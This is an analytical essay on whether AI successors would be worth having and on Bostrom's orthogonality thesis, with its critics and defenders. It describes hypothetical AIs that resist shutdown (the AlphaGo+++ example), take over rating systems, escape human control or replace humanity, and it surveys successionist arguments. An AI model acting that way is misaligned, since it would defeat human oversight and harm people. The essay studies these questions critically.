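Bostrom gave three reasons why eudaemonic agents might need a subsidy, even though people today pay for their own leisure without one. Powerful rivals might rob them, or lobby for laws that amount to robbery. Their own values, or their children's, might drift over very long periods. And a future that contains play is a public good. Even if a million people want it, each knows that one contribution would make almost no difference, so they all spend their money on something else.

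The tax also has to apply everywhere. If one country subsidises music and its neighbour doesn't, the neighbour grows faster, and selection starts again between countries. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control evolution. He said this could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, a machine, or even a shared moral code that enforces itself. He also acknowledged the risk that it could become a permanent, global, oppressive regime. In his later argument about superintelligence, a singleton is also the kind of agent best placed to take humanity's resources, so creating one to control evolution could make that danger worse.

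### Shulman's reply

Bostrom's argument assumes that eudaemonic agents spend resources on play while they are still competing. The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that they could put off play until the competition is over. He imagined two civilisations that start settling an empty universe at about the same time, using self-copying probes. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with happy people, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible.

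The Eudaimonians can nearly keep pace with the Locusts, even though the Locusts seem to have the advantage because they carry nothing they don't need for the race. The Eudaimonians' probes can behave just like the Locusts' until they reach the most distant galaxies, and only then turn to creating happy lives. The only extra thing they carry is an instruction to do so, a tiny addition to the data that any such probe needs. Shulman suggested that this might slow them by one part in a trillion. At that rate, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind by the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years.

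Even that handicap would eventually decide the race if the universe were endless, but the race will end because expansion carries distant galaxies out of reach. Error-correcting codes would also make accidental changes to agents' goals very rare, and agents generally have reasons to prevent deliberate ones.

So selection need not erase values. It favours certain behaviour, and agents with very different final goals can all adopt that behaviour for as long as they have to. This is a good answer to Bostrom if the competition eventually ends. In a crowded economy of uploads it may not, and an upload that puts off music until the pressure eases might put it off for ever. Bostrom himself mentioned eudaemonic agents who survive only by keeping their inclinations "perpetually suppressed". Agents that wait also need great self-control, which is probably easier to build into a probe than to find in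 a person, and they must be able to defend the territory they have settled without using up all their resources.

Shulman's reply applies equally to bad or pointless goals. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can wait as long to pursue it as one whose goal is to make people happy. If the reply is right, what fills the universe depends more on the competitors' original goals than on which of them competes hardest.

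### Selection inside a singleton

A singleton would face no selection from outside unless it met another civilisation. Selection would continue inside it, because some agents would still copy themselves more than others and some firms would still grow faster, but the singleton could choose what that selection favours. Bostrom accepted this and said that a singleton would have to regulate its own members so that no challenger emerged. For distant colonies, he proposed giving every settler a fundamental desire to obey the basic laws and to produce only offspring that share the desire.

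Selection could also act before the singleton forms. If a long contest rewards agents that neglect music, the winner may not want to bring music back. Bostrom thought that even an all-out conflict might leave some eudaemonic agents safe, if they had joined the winning alliance and its members could bind themselves permanently. But he considered this a wasteful and dangerous route to a singleton that people could create directly. To protect human goods, a singleton would have to form early, while agents who care about those goods still have the power to shape it. It would also have to be right about which lives are worth living, because nobody could replace it.

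### Whether successors would be worth having

Moravec approved of machine heirs because they would carry on from human culture. Bostrom agreed that it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, but he required successors to be conscious and have a welfare that matters. Otherwise, he wrote, there would be "nobody there to benefit" from all the wealth. Consciousness is not enough either, since the workers in his second scenario are conscious but lead impoverished lives. Moravec's reason for approval does not distinguish these cases, because an Exe that feels nothing can descend from a human company as directly as one that loves music.

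*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the choice as a number, λ. At λ = 0, which the paper calls the Parasite View, resources that AI agents use for their own ends count as pure waste. At λ = 1, the Successor View, this consumption counts as the valid welfare of humanity's descendants. If people consume 100 and AIs consume 900, total welfare is 100 on the first view and 1,000 on the second. The paper treats λ as a choice for society. On Bostrom's view, society could choose wrongly, because the AIs' 900 benefits nobody if they feel nothing.

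The true value might even be negative. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* warns that an advanced AI might run vast numbers of subroutines similar enough to the pain programs in human brains to count as suffering. The paper puts the probability that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduces at about 70 per cent. That estimate leaves out happiness, so it does not imply that such a future would be bad overall.

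People who want AI to succeed humanity are still few, but they have become easier to find. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised a symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor" in New York in September 2025 (Vox, *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, 2026). Shapiro, a former believer, sets out the case for and against in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), and describes Faggella as arguing that humans have a moral duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that some successionists explicitly oppose human torment and destruction but remain open to replacement.

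Others see succession by machines as humanity's purpose. In Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, Ginevra Davis proposed that "man evolved to mine the silicon". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said in *Can Humanity Survive AI* that human understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans".

Elon Musk's position is less clear. In 2014 he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for machine intelligence, meaning the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition" for a boot loader. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) noted that he still had concerns about AI safety. Many readers nevertheless took him to mean that machines should replace people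 (Torres, 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*), although his post did not say that humans would have to disappear.

The case for succession has some force. Shapiro now rejects it but still grants that nothing physical makes humans special unless they have something like souls. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025), also critical, acknowledges that humanity has left many people in injustice and suffering, and that standing in the way of something better can look like parochial selfishness. Successionists also expect that AIs could become morally better than humans.

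These arguments support the idea that machine lives could matter as much as human ones, but they don't show that human lives would stop mattering. Parents can hope that their children will be better people than they are without concluding that they themselves should die. A morally superior successor would presumably care about the people it was replacing. A successionist could answer that the same resources would support more or better lives in machines. That is a serious argument if only total well-being matters, but it would equally justify replacing people with happier people, which few would accept. As for humanity's purpose, Bostrom observed that if a plague killed all mammals, the germs would have proved fitter, but that would not make the outcome good.

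Critics of succession also face difficulties. At the symposium, the former congressman Brad Carson said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella told him that most people in the room disagreed. Carson's view is sensible if AIs feel nothing, but keeping conscious AIs as tools may wrong them, so he needs to explain what people would owe such AIs. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accused Sutton and Google's co-founder Larry Page of "playing dice" with humanity. That objection is strong for now, because nobody can check whether a proposed successor is conscious, and extinction is irreversible. But it is a reason to wait, and it would weaken if people learned how to check.

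Torres (2026) objected in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label obscures a larger group. Many people who reject replacement by AI still want posthumans to take over from the biological species, provided the posthumans are transformed versions of us, such as uploads. Bostrom's first scenario should worry this group, because it starts with uploads of particular people and ends with no conscious beings. Some of the podcast guests whom Koçak and colleagues studied took comfort in an even weaker kind of continuity, in which machines carry human knowledge and DNA into space after people on Earth have died out. Because these would only be records of human life, they would meet Bostrom's condition only if someone conscious found them.

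A separate proposal is that people survive but hand over control to AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, considered this more common in San Francisco than succession. The writer Scott Alexander, for example, would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit if people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubted that they could ever establish this, and asked where most of humanity would get to consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, reported that several people at AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, had rejected the idea. Mowshowitz argued that they had no better plan for superintelligence, and that every alternative he knew of was at least as bad, except not building it.

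Human friendship, art and play could survive a handover, but succession would at best replace them with the successors' own. Human extinction would be less bad if it left successors with rich lives than if it left the universe empty. But those successors could not compensate the people who died, whose friendships and unfinished work would end too.

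## Whether a very intelligent mind can be indifferent to human goods

If Shulman is right that competitors' original goals matter more than how hard they compete, much depends on whether a very intelligent agent could start with goals that leave out human goods, and then keep them. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is true, intelligence does not guarantee that an agent will be moral, though many people seem to expect that it does. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, described an unspoken assumption that improving a machine's performance would also make it moral.

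### Why human motives are a poor guide

Bostrom introduced the paperclip maker in 2003 to illustrate that "artificial intellects need not have humanlike motives". He paired it with a friendlier, less-quoted example, a superintelligence that wants only to serve humanity and never wishes to be free. Unlike most human slaves, a machine need not resent serving. So people who expect a machine to rebel and people who expect it to be kind may both be wrongly assuming that it has humanlike motives.

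In his 2012 paper, Bostrom argued that people misjudge how much minds can differ because they know only human ones. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had utterly different minds, but their brains had almost the same architecture, and their minds would be very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Bostrom borrowed an illustration from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who described old science-fiction magazine covers on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and probably never considered why an insect would find her attractive too.

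An intelligent alien would probably share more motives with people than a machine would. If the alien had evolved among others of its kind, it might resent free-riders or worry about its reputation. An artificial mind need not have such a history. Training on human writing may connect it to human motives in a different way, but that makes some values more likely without ruling out others.

### Knowing, enjoying and valuing

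A superintelligence could know what people enjoy without being able to enjoy it. It could also understand and share those enjoyments without valuing anyone's enjoyment. The same is true of people. A father who puts on a cartoon for the fortieth time can no longer enjoy it, but he knows which scene will make his daughter laugh, and he values her enjoyment. A romance fraudster knows what his victim longs for and may be capable of love himself, but he doesn't value her happiness.

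*What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015) argued that superintelligences could reliably benefit people only if they understood "from the inside" what pleasant and distressing experiences are like. That may be true, since a carer who has never felt pain could easily misjudge it. But this understanding doesn't guarantee concern for people, since a fraudster can have plenty of it and mostly become better at fraud as a result.

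A paperclip maker could understand ethics perfectly and still want only paperclips, so a model's understanding of ethics doesn't count against the orthogonality thesis. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) used a language model to analyse why AIs and robots make bad decisions in 13,058 moments from 783 works of science fiction. Misinterpreted instructions accounted for 14.8 per cent and lack of empathy for only 0.5 per cent. The paper also reported that a model showed an understanding of ethics and human intentions in the paperclip scenario. It confused understanding with valuing when it took this as a challenge to the thesis, though the result may be a good sign of how that model would behave.

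### What the thesis claims

Bostrom described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". His thesis is that on a graph with intelligence along the bottom and final goals up the side, more or less every point represents a possible agent. In the narrow sense of "intelligence" that Bostrom used, an engineer can make a chess program more intelligent without changing its goal of winning.

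The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may not have the memory to hold a complicated goal. A mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a defence of the thesis, Armstrong conceded that it is false if taken literally. He excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals too complex to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to check. Neither exclusion rules out a superintelligence that is indifferent to human goods, because a paperclip maker's goal need not mention intelligence, and leaving out human goods generally makes a goal simpler.

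*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the orthogonality thesis a more modest reading, on which skill at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee that a system will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Bostrom's warning requires only that some possible superintelligences give human goods no weight, whether or not others could devote themselves to collecting stamps.

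### What a critic would have to deny

Armstrong defended the thesis by drawing out what its critics would have to believe. He started with AIXI, a mathematical design for an agent that would maximise any reward signal its creators chose. AIXI cannot be computed, so nobody could run it. But suppose its goal were to make paperclips, and it tried to design the best paperclip maker that could exist in the real world. Anyone who denies that a highly capable paperclip maker is possible must believe that even this ideal designer would fail.

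A critic must therefore hold that there is some goal for which a society with huge resources, a strong motive and a million years to work on the problem could neither build a capable agent with that goal nor pursue the goal effectively itself. This is hard to believe, because people pursue all kinds of goals effectively when someone pays or threatens them. Armstrong observed that a gun to the head changes what a person works for without changing how intelligent the person is.

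He also imagined an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Someone connects it to a much simpler planner whose goal is to make paperclips. The planner uses the oracle to find which of its options would lead to the most paperclips, and takes that one. Together they form a superintelligent agent whose goal is to make paperclips.

A critic could reply that the oracle would see what the planner was doing and refuse to help. But then the oracle has goals of its own, and the critic needs to explain why nobody could build a predictor without them. Any superintelligence has to predict the results of its own actions to plan. It would be odd if that skill worked for good goals but failed for bad ones. Armstrong admitted that his arguments make it more likely, but do not prove, that people could build agents with any goal they liked.

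Existing AI systems provide some evidence too. In reinforcement learning, engineers reward a system for certain outcomes so that it gets better at producing them. Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that they can train a system this way to pursue more or less any reward, including pointless ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points very effectively by moving in circles indefinitely.

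Dung left open whether almost any reward could also produce abilities as broad as a superintelligence's. If only a few kinds of reward can, a superintelligence's possible goals may be narrower than Bostrom thought. Someone would still have to show that the remaining goals include human goods.

### If beliefs can motivate

A sufficiently intelligent machine might come to believe that human goods matter, but that belief might not change what it does. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot motivate action. A woman who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry. On the Humean theory of motivation, moral beliefs likewise motivate only those who have a relevant desire, such as a desire to do right. If Hume was right, a machine with no such desire could learn every moral truth and go on making paperclips.

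Hume's theory is disputed, so Bostrom did not rely on it. He described three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves.

The agent might have another desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) compares a paperclip maker's dedication to that of an addict who robs his poor old mother to buy heroin. The addict may sincerely believe that this is wrong, and the belief may even make him reluctant, but he does it anyway.

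A very intelligent mind might also never form the motivating beliefs. This is harder to accept if the mind outperforms people in practically every field, since ethics is one of those fields. It becomes more plausible if moral beliefs depend on some special sensitivity that doesn't help with prediction or planning.

Finally, someone might build a system that has nothing like human beliefs and desires. A program that searches through billions of plans and picks the one with the highest score may have no internal state that corresponds to believing that killing is wrong. Nobody knows whether such a program could become superintelligent. Bostrom claimed only that if it could, and if its designers could give it any goal, the thesis would hold.

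### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Some philosophers think that certain goals are irrational in themselves, and a superintelligence would presumably be rational. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those on Tuesdays. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a mildly painful one on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs, and when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this pattern of concern was irrational.

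Bostrom replied that he could leave open whether the man is irrational. The man may lack some sensitivity to good reasons, but he could still be excellent at predicting and planning, which is all Bostrom meant by intelligence. Similarly, a machine that wants to cover the Earth with paperclips might be deeply irrational in Parfit's sense and still be able to do it.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubted that the man could plan so well. He used the philosopher Sharon Street's version of the story, in which Hortense books painful operations for Tuesdays to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel. So she has to plot against her Tuesday self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital, even though that self will know every detail of the plan. Petersen concluded that Hortense in effect changes her final goals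 twice a week, which is poor planning by Bostrom's own standards.

This is a fair criticism of the example. But Hortense gets into trouble because her concerns keep changing, not because they are strange. A paperclip maker wants the same thing on Tuesday as on Monday, so unlike Hortense, it doesn't need thugs. Petersen also accepted that a person who felt calm about pain every Tuesday, and knew it in advance, could be indifferent to future Tuesdays without conflict.

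### The objection from moral insight

People who expect a superintelligence to be good often have something like this argument in mind:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants.
2. A superintelligence would find them.
3. Finding them would move it to act on them, whatever its goals had been.
4. Acting on them would mean protecting human goods.
5. Therefore a superintelligence would protect human goods.

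Häggström called the combination of the first three premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order", because philosophers dispute all three. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cited, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that objective moral truths exist. About 41 per cent favoured internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements necessarily motivate whoever makes them, and 45 per cent rejected it. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent of the specialists would hold both. Dung noted that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

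#### Would it find the truths?

*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the same sense as mathematical ones, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will agree about morality. Bostrom would accept much of this. He wrote in a 2003 paper that, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning and evidence, a superintelligence could do it better than people can. But in the same paper he insisted that designers must choose its original motivations with great care, which would be unnecessary if good reasoning produced good motives.

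The philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung discussed, gave another reason to expect a superintelligence to have moral ability. People may learn to respond to moral and non-moral features of a situation together, so that damage to one ability impairs the other. Railton cited the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If the two abilities are also connected in machines, it would be hard to build a superintelligence without moral understanding.

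History provides examples on both sides. In a summary of his paper, Dung repeated the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and other intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. Armstrong, however, listed scientists who did evil, including Philipp Lenard, a Nobel-winning physicist and Nazi, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological weapons programme. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) remarked in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that it is easy to find intelligent people who are immoral and unintelligent people who are thoroughly decent.

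None of this is strong evidence about machines. The scientists Aaronson discusses had other reasons to oppose a regime that drove many of their colleagues from their jobs. More importantly, all these people had human emotions. Even if intelligence and decency are strongly linked among humans, that might be only because intelligence helps people act on sympathies they already have.

#### Would finding them change its goals?

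*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that warnings about superintelligence rely on two different meanings of "intelligence". A machine that could escape human control would need general intelligence, the broad kind that people have. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. People with general intelligence can step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide it is better to let the child win.

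Müller and Cannon imagined AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. According to the usual warnings, it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and even that it should kill all humans to improve its chances, but apparently it could never think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon found this limit arbitrary. They asked why a machine clever enough to look beyond the board would stop before questioning its goal.

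There is a reason for the line, however. A machine that wants to win at Go should think about its power supply, because a power cut would stop it winning. It has no similar reason to give up winning for another goal. It could consider doing so, but it would judge the idea by the goal it already had. Häggström described a paperclip maker that wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs some test of which goal is better, and since it still wants paperclips, it asks which goal would lead to more of them, which is usually the one it already has.

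The same reasoning supports Bostrom's hope that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly. He wrote that a true friend wants to go on caring about you, and that anyone who tries to become someone who wants to hurt you is not your friend. If this reasoning is right, an indifferent superintelligence would also stay indifferent.

Stable goals can still change under pressure. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI orders the paperclip maker to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The other AI will build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys, but will smash it and destroy every paperclip it can find if it refuses. The paperclip maker changes its goal because that will lead to more paperclips, not because of any truth about ethics.

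People sometimes change their deepest goals without being threatened. Petersen's example is Scrooge, who comes to value good cheer over money. Bostrom explained such changes by saying that people have many competing drives and often no clear top goal, so his argument about goal stability may not apply to them. It may not apply to a machine with a similar jumble of goals either. After reflecting, such a machine might start or stop caring about people.

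Häggström also acknowledged that his defence was partly circular. It assumes that a mind can have a stable goal of making paperclips, and anyone who believes that moral truths motivate every intelligent mind would deny this. Kant is the best-known source of that belief. As Müller and Cannon described his view, greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motivation to act on it. If Kant is right, a machine that became more intelligent might become more moral. But he may have meant a kind of rationality that already includes being moral, in which case a machine could become far better at planning without becoming more rational in his sense.

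Dung argued that internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong has some motivation to avoid it, does not guarantee that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers, give wise advice and feel no motivation to follow it. Strict internalists accept that such a person could exist, but say that he isn't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because he uses the word "wrong" without fully meaning it. If a superintelligence announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, they could likewise conclude that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung called "not comforting".

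So internalism supports one premise but weakens another. If a mind must be moved by a moral truth to count as having found it, then finding moral truths takes more than getting the answers right, and intelligence may not be enough. If getting the answers right is enough, a superintelligence would probably find moral truths but might not care about them. The objection works only if there is a sense of "finding" in which intelligence guarantees finding moral truths and finding them guarantees motivation, and nobody has shown that there is one.

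Weaker forms of internalism give even less reason to expect a superintelligence to care about human goods. On some, moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal, and a superintelligence might not be. On others, stronger motives can outweigh the moral one, as they do in addicts.

### Machines that must learn what they want

Petersen defended moral machines without assuming that moral truths exist independently of anyone's goals. He started from the practical problem that even "make paperclips" is too vague to program. Do staples count? Do paperclips count if they are twenty nanometres long, or if nobody is left to use them? Programmers couldn't answer every question like this in advance, so the machine would have to work out for itself what its goal meant.

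An agent ordinarily tests a new goal against a deeper one. For example, a machine can learn that mining ore is worthwhile because ore helps it make paperclips. It can't learn its deepest goal this way, since it has no deeper goal to test it against. Petersen proposed that it would look for coherence instead, adjusting its beliefs and possible goals until they fitted together as well as possible.

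The rest of Petersen's argument moves from the machine's own goals to everyone's. Software can copy, split and rewrite itself, so there is often no clear answer to which future program is the same agent. A machine that wants its plans to succeed must therefore treat its successors' goals as continuous with its own. Petersen thought that coherence would also lead it to consider its designers' goals, including why they wanted paperclips. Since no sharp line separates the designers' goals from other people's, the machine would eventually try to reconcile the goals of all creatures, which he suggested is roughly what ethical reasoning is. He put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be "superethical" at about 30 per cent.

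The argument is weakest where it looks back from the machine to its designers. A daughter may know that her parents always meant her to be a dentist, understand exactly why, and still become a plumber without being incoherent. A machine has a reason to influence its successors, because they can carry out its plans, but that doesn't give it a reason to follow its designers' wishes. Coherence alone doesn't ensure kindness either. Petersen cited the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula whose aim is to maximise suffering.

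Petersen's argument is more convincing for a machine whose instructions already refer to what people want. *A testable approach to AI value alignment* makes a similar point about goals that describe something the machine has to discover. If designers tell a machine to promote human flourishing, it can't rationally decide that flourishing means whatever it likes, any more than a doctor can decide that health means having red hair. But then the designers have supplied the concern for people, and the machine only has to work out the details. Petersen accepted that his argument doesn't cover goals simple enough to program exactly. If someone could define a paperclip precisely, and a goal defined that way were enough to produce a superintelligence, he wrote, "we would still be in serious trouble".

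### Whether intelligence already contains values

A newer objection is that intelligence and values are never really separate. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes that the ability to achieve goals is completely separate from the criteria for deciding which goals are worth pursuing. In living things the two do develop together. Bats evolved echolocation because it helped them avoid obstacles and catch food, and an animal that valued nothing would have little use for it.

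But intelligence can always serve some values without serving human ones. A bat's hearing serves the bat, and a much more intelligent bat might still have no interest in music or friendship between people. The objection suggests that paperclips would be an odd goal for an evolved mind, but it gives no reason why such a mind would care about human goods. It is even weaker when applied to a machine whose designers choose its goals.

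*Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* makes a more limited claim. It grants that the argument for arbitrary final goals seems strong, but doubts that an agent could pursue such a goal without any moral reasoning. A machine running a paperclip company would probably do better if it kept its contracts and understood what its customers thought was fair. But it would be honest only because honesty helped it make paperclips, and it would have no reason to continue once lying worked better.

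Bostrom and his critics may both be too extreme. Häggström credited Armstrong with the suggestion that a reflective mind's goals move through the space of possible goals until they settle. They could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but only in a single place if the Moral Realism Tall Order holds. There might instead be a moderate number of resting places, as a marble rolled across a bumpy field will end up in one of several hollows. Designers would then have less freedom than Bostrom supposed, and they would need to give the machine starting goals that lead to a good resting place.

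### Whether a moral mind would put humans first

A superintelligence that discovered and followed the moral truth might still be bad for people. Häggström recounted an example from Bostrom's 2014 book, in which the truth is that only pleasure matters and more of it is always better. A superintelligence would then turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are almost certainly a poor arrangement, so it would replace them.

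This machine would not be indifferent to people, because it would value their pleasure as much as any other. But it would then find a more efficient way to produce pleasure. Friendship, art and knowledge would matter to it only as sources of pleasure, and it would drop them if it found a better source. Bostrom suggested a compromise that would reserve the Milky Way for humans and other creatures and turn almost everything else into hedonium. People could choose this compromise only if they could still decide a machine's values, and they couldn't do that if the truth about pleasure compelled every superintelligence to act on it.

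D'Alessandro (2024) notes in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that many researchers hope AI systems with suitable ethical rules would be unlikely to destroy or disempower humanity, and that deontology, an ethics of duties and prohibitions, looks like an attractive source of such rules. A strict rule against killing would protect people from being turned into hedonium, but it wouldn't require a machine to leave them in charge or help them keep their music, and it might not stop the machine from using land that future generations would need.

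*What might superintelligences value?* raised the stranger possibility that superintelligences, in trying to understand the universe, might discover a cosmic purpose, or a God, to whom humans are irrelevant. Minds that people had designed to be friendly might then abandon humans with some regret. Oxford University Press added that efforts to build friendly machines could backfire because only minds with a rich understanding of goals and experience would be open to such a discovery, while a machine focused only on making paperclips might never notice it.

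Müller and Cannon did not advocate human extinction, but they wrote that there are some arguments for it as the ethically best outcome, and thought that "risk" would then be the wrong word. Dung likewise thought that people probably ought not to resist extinction if it were morally good. If that is right, a machine's moral insight might not keep people alive. People would also need to know whether the machine had really found the moral truth, and they would struggle to check the reasoning of a mind so far ahead of theirs.

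It can still be reasonable to want moral progress from machines. Muehlhauser and Bostrom imagined the ancient Greeks building machines that enforced Greek values forever, including slavery. They suggested giving machines a procedure for working out what people would value if they knew more and were wiser. Designers would give such a machine the goal of using its moral insight on behalf of people, so nobody would have to hope that the insight would produce that goal.

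### Possible and likely

The objection from moral insight does not show that a very intelligent mind cannot be indifferent to human goods, and Armstrong's arguments make it hard to see what would. But the orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible, and such a mind could be possible yet very unlikely.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticized people who defend the modest claim that unfriendly AI is possible and then argue as if they had shown that it is likely. Bostrom noted in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence some arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans. Armstrong said that for designers the thesis is mainly a warning that they cannot rely on a machine's intelligence to give it the right goals. Particular teams will build the first such machines using particular methods, which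 will probably aim at a small part of the range of possible goals. The thesis does not establish how likely it is that the goals they reach will leave out human goods.

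## What values a trained superintelligence would be likely to have

A superintelligence is more likely to have goals that leave out human goods if such goals are easier to build. Bostrom thought a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to give a machine than human-like values.

### Writing a goal and training one

The claim is persuasive if a programmer has to write the goal by hand. To make a machine count sand, she can define a number that goes up by one whenever a camera detects a new grain. There is no such number for friendship, so she would have to define a friend, decide how much loyalty should weigh against honesty, and allow for times when it is kindest to leave somebody alone.

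A programmer who tried to give a machine human values would probably fail, for reasons that *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* sets out. People use more criteria than they can list even when they buy a household product, and they are unaware of most of their values, so they cannot write them down. When they try, they tend to produce a simpler goal by accident. The paper repeats Yudkowsky's example of a machine that tries to make people happy and measures its success by counting smiles. The most efficient way to raise the count is to fill the universe with tiny smiley faces. The programmer might therefore end up with something much like a machine that counts grains of sand.

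Developers train a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, instead of writing its goals. The model first learns to predict the next word in billions of human documents. People then rate its answers, and further training makes the kinds of answer they liked more common. Developers also reward it for completing tasks, such as writing a program that works.

Bostrom's claim that simple goals are easier to give an AI than human values provides little reason to expect a language model to have a simple goal, because training on human text nearly reverses the difficulty. A model that has learned from billions of documents can discuss friendship sensibly before anyone tries to teach it about the subject, while a developer who wanted it to care only about sand would have to train away almost everything else.

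The claim is stronger for machines that learn from rewards alone. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to far surpassing every human player in three days, without seeing any human games. It had no human writing to learn human values from. If developers reach superintelligence mainly by rewarding results, and use human text only as a starting point, the rewards might shape the machine's goals more than the text does.

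### Inheriting values from people

Bostrom did think some machines might get their values from people, which he called "predictability through inheritance". His example was a brain emulation, or upload, which might keep the motives of the person whose brain it copies, even after engineers made it superintelligent. He urged caution, because the copying or the later enhancement could easily corrupt those motives.

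A language model inherits human values less directly than a brain emulation does. Suppose a woman loves her sister. An emulation of her brain contains whatever her love consists of. A model trained on her letters learns to predict what she would write about her sister, and to do this well it needs some representation of what she cares about. But the model could have that representation without caring about the sister, just as a fraudster can know what his victim longs for. The model has also learned from letters by people who hate their sisters, and it can imitate them too.

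Some researchers think of a language model as a huge number of possible characters with no stable identity, a view described in *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026). On this view, the later stages of training bring out one character, such as a patient assistant, while the others remain available.

Language models almost certainly inherit knowledge of human values, and they may inherit some of the values. Bostrom's worry about corruption applies to them even more than to emulations, because further training is a routine part of making them. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared about 150,000 model responses with data from 95,000 people on the same ten dimensions of value. The advanced models clustered around a narrow, idealised core instead of spreading out as people do, which suggests that they reflect people's idea of a good answer more than the variety of actual people.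 We can't tell from questionnaires whether a model would act on such answers.

### The case for pessimism

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. MIRI's essay, written independently of the book, argues that developers grow AIs rather than design them. They can measure a system's behaviour and adjust the system until it behaves better, but they have no method for giving it a particular goal or checking that it has that goal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the book for the related point that training rewards a system for doing what the trainer wants, but why the system does it is largely unknown, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour.

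Suppose developers train a medical assistant by rewarding it for kind and accurate answers. The trained assistant might have the goal of keeping patients well, getting high ratings, or ending conversations with the words "thank you". As long as it can only answer questions, it would give kind and accurate answers and earn the same reward with any of these goals, so the reward does not favor caring about patients over the other two. The goals would lead to different behavior if the assistant became powerful enough to take over the rating system, or to produce thank-yous without any patients.

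Contraception is the standard illustration. Natural selection left people with a desire for sex but, as the neglect of sperm banks suggests, little desire for reproductive success. Contraception lets them satisfy the first desire without having children, and biologists who understand what natural selection favoured use it as readily as anyone else. MIRI gives a similar example about food. A taste for sweet and fatty things once led people to eat well but now leads them to junk food. The institute expects training to give AIs goals that are unpredictable stand-ins for what developers wanted, and its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments act aggressively.

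The analogy with evolution shows that selection for one thing can produce minds that want something else, and that those minds may still want it after learning what they were selected for. It is less convincing as a forecast. Evolution could not foresee contraception, whereas developers can imagine situations where a system might go wrong, test it in them and retrain it. Our ancestors also had no concept of a gene, so selection could hardly have made them want to spread theirs. A language model already has a concept of human welfare by the time people start rating its answers, so training on those ratings might attach its goals to that concept.

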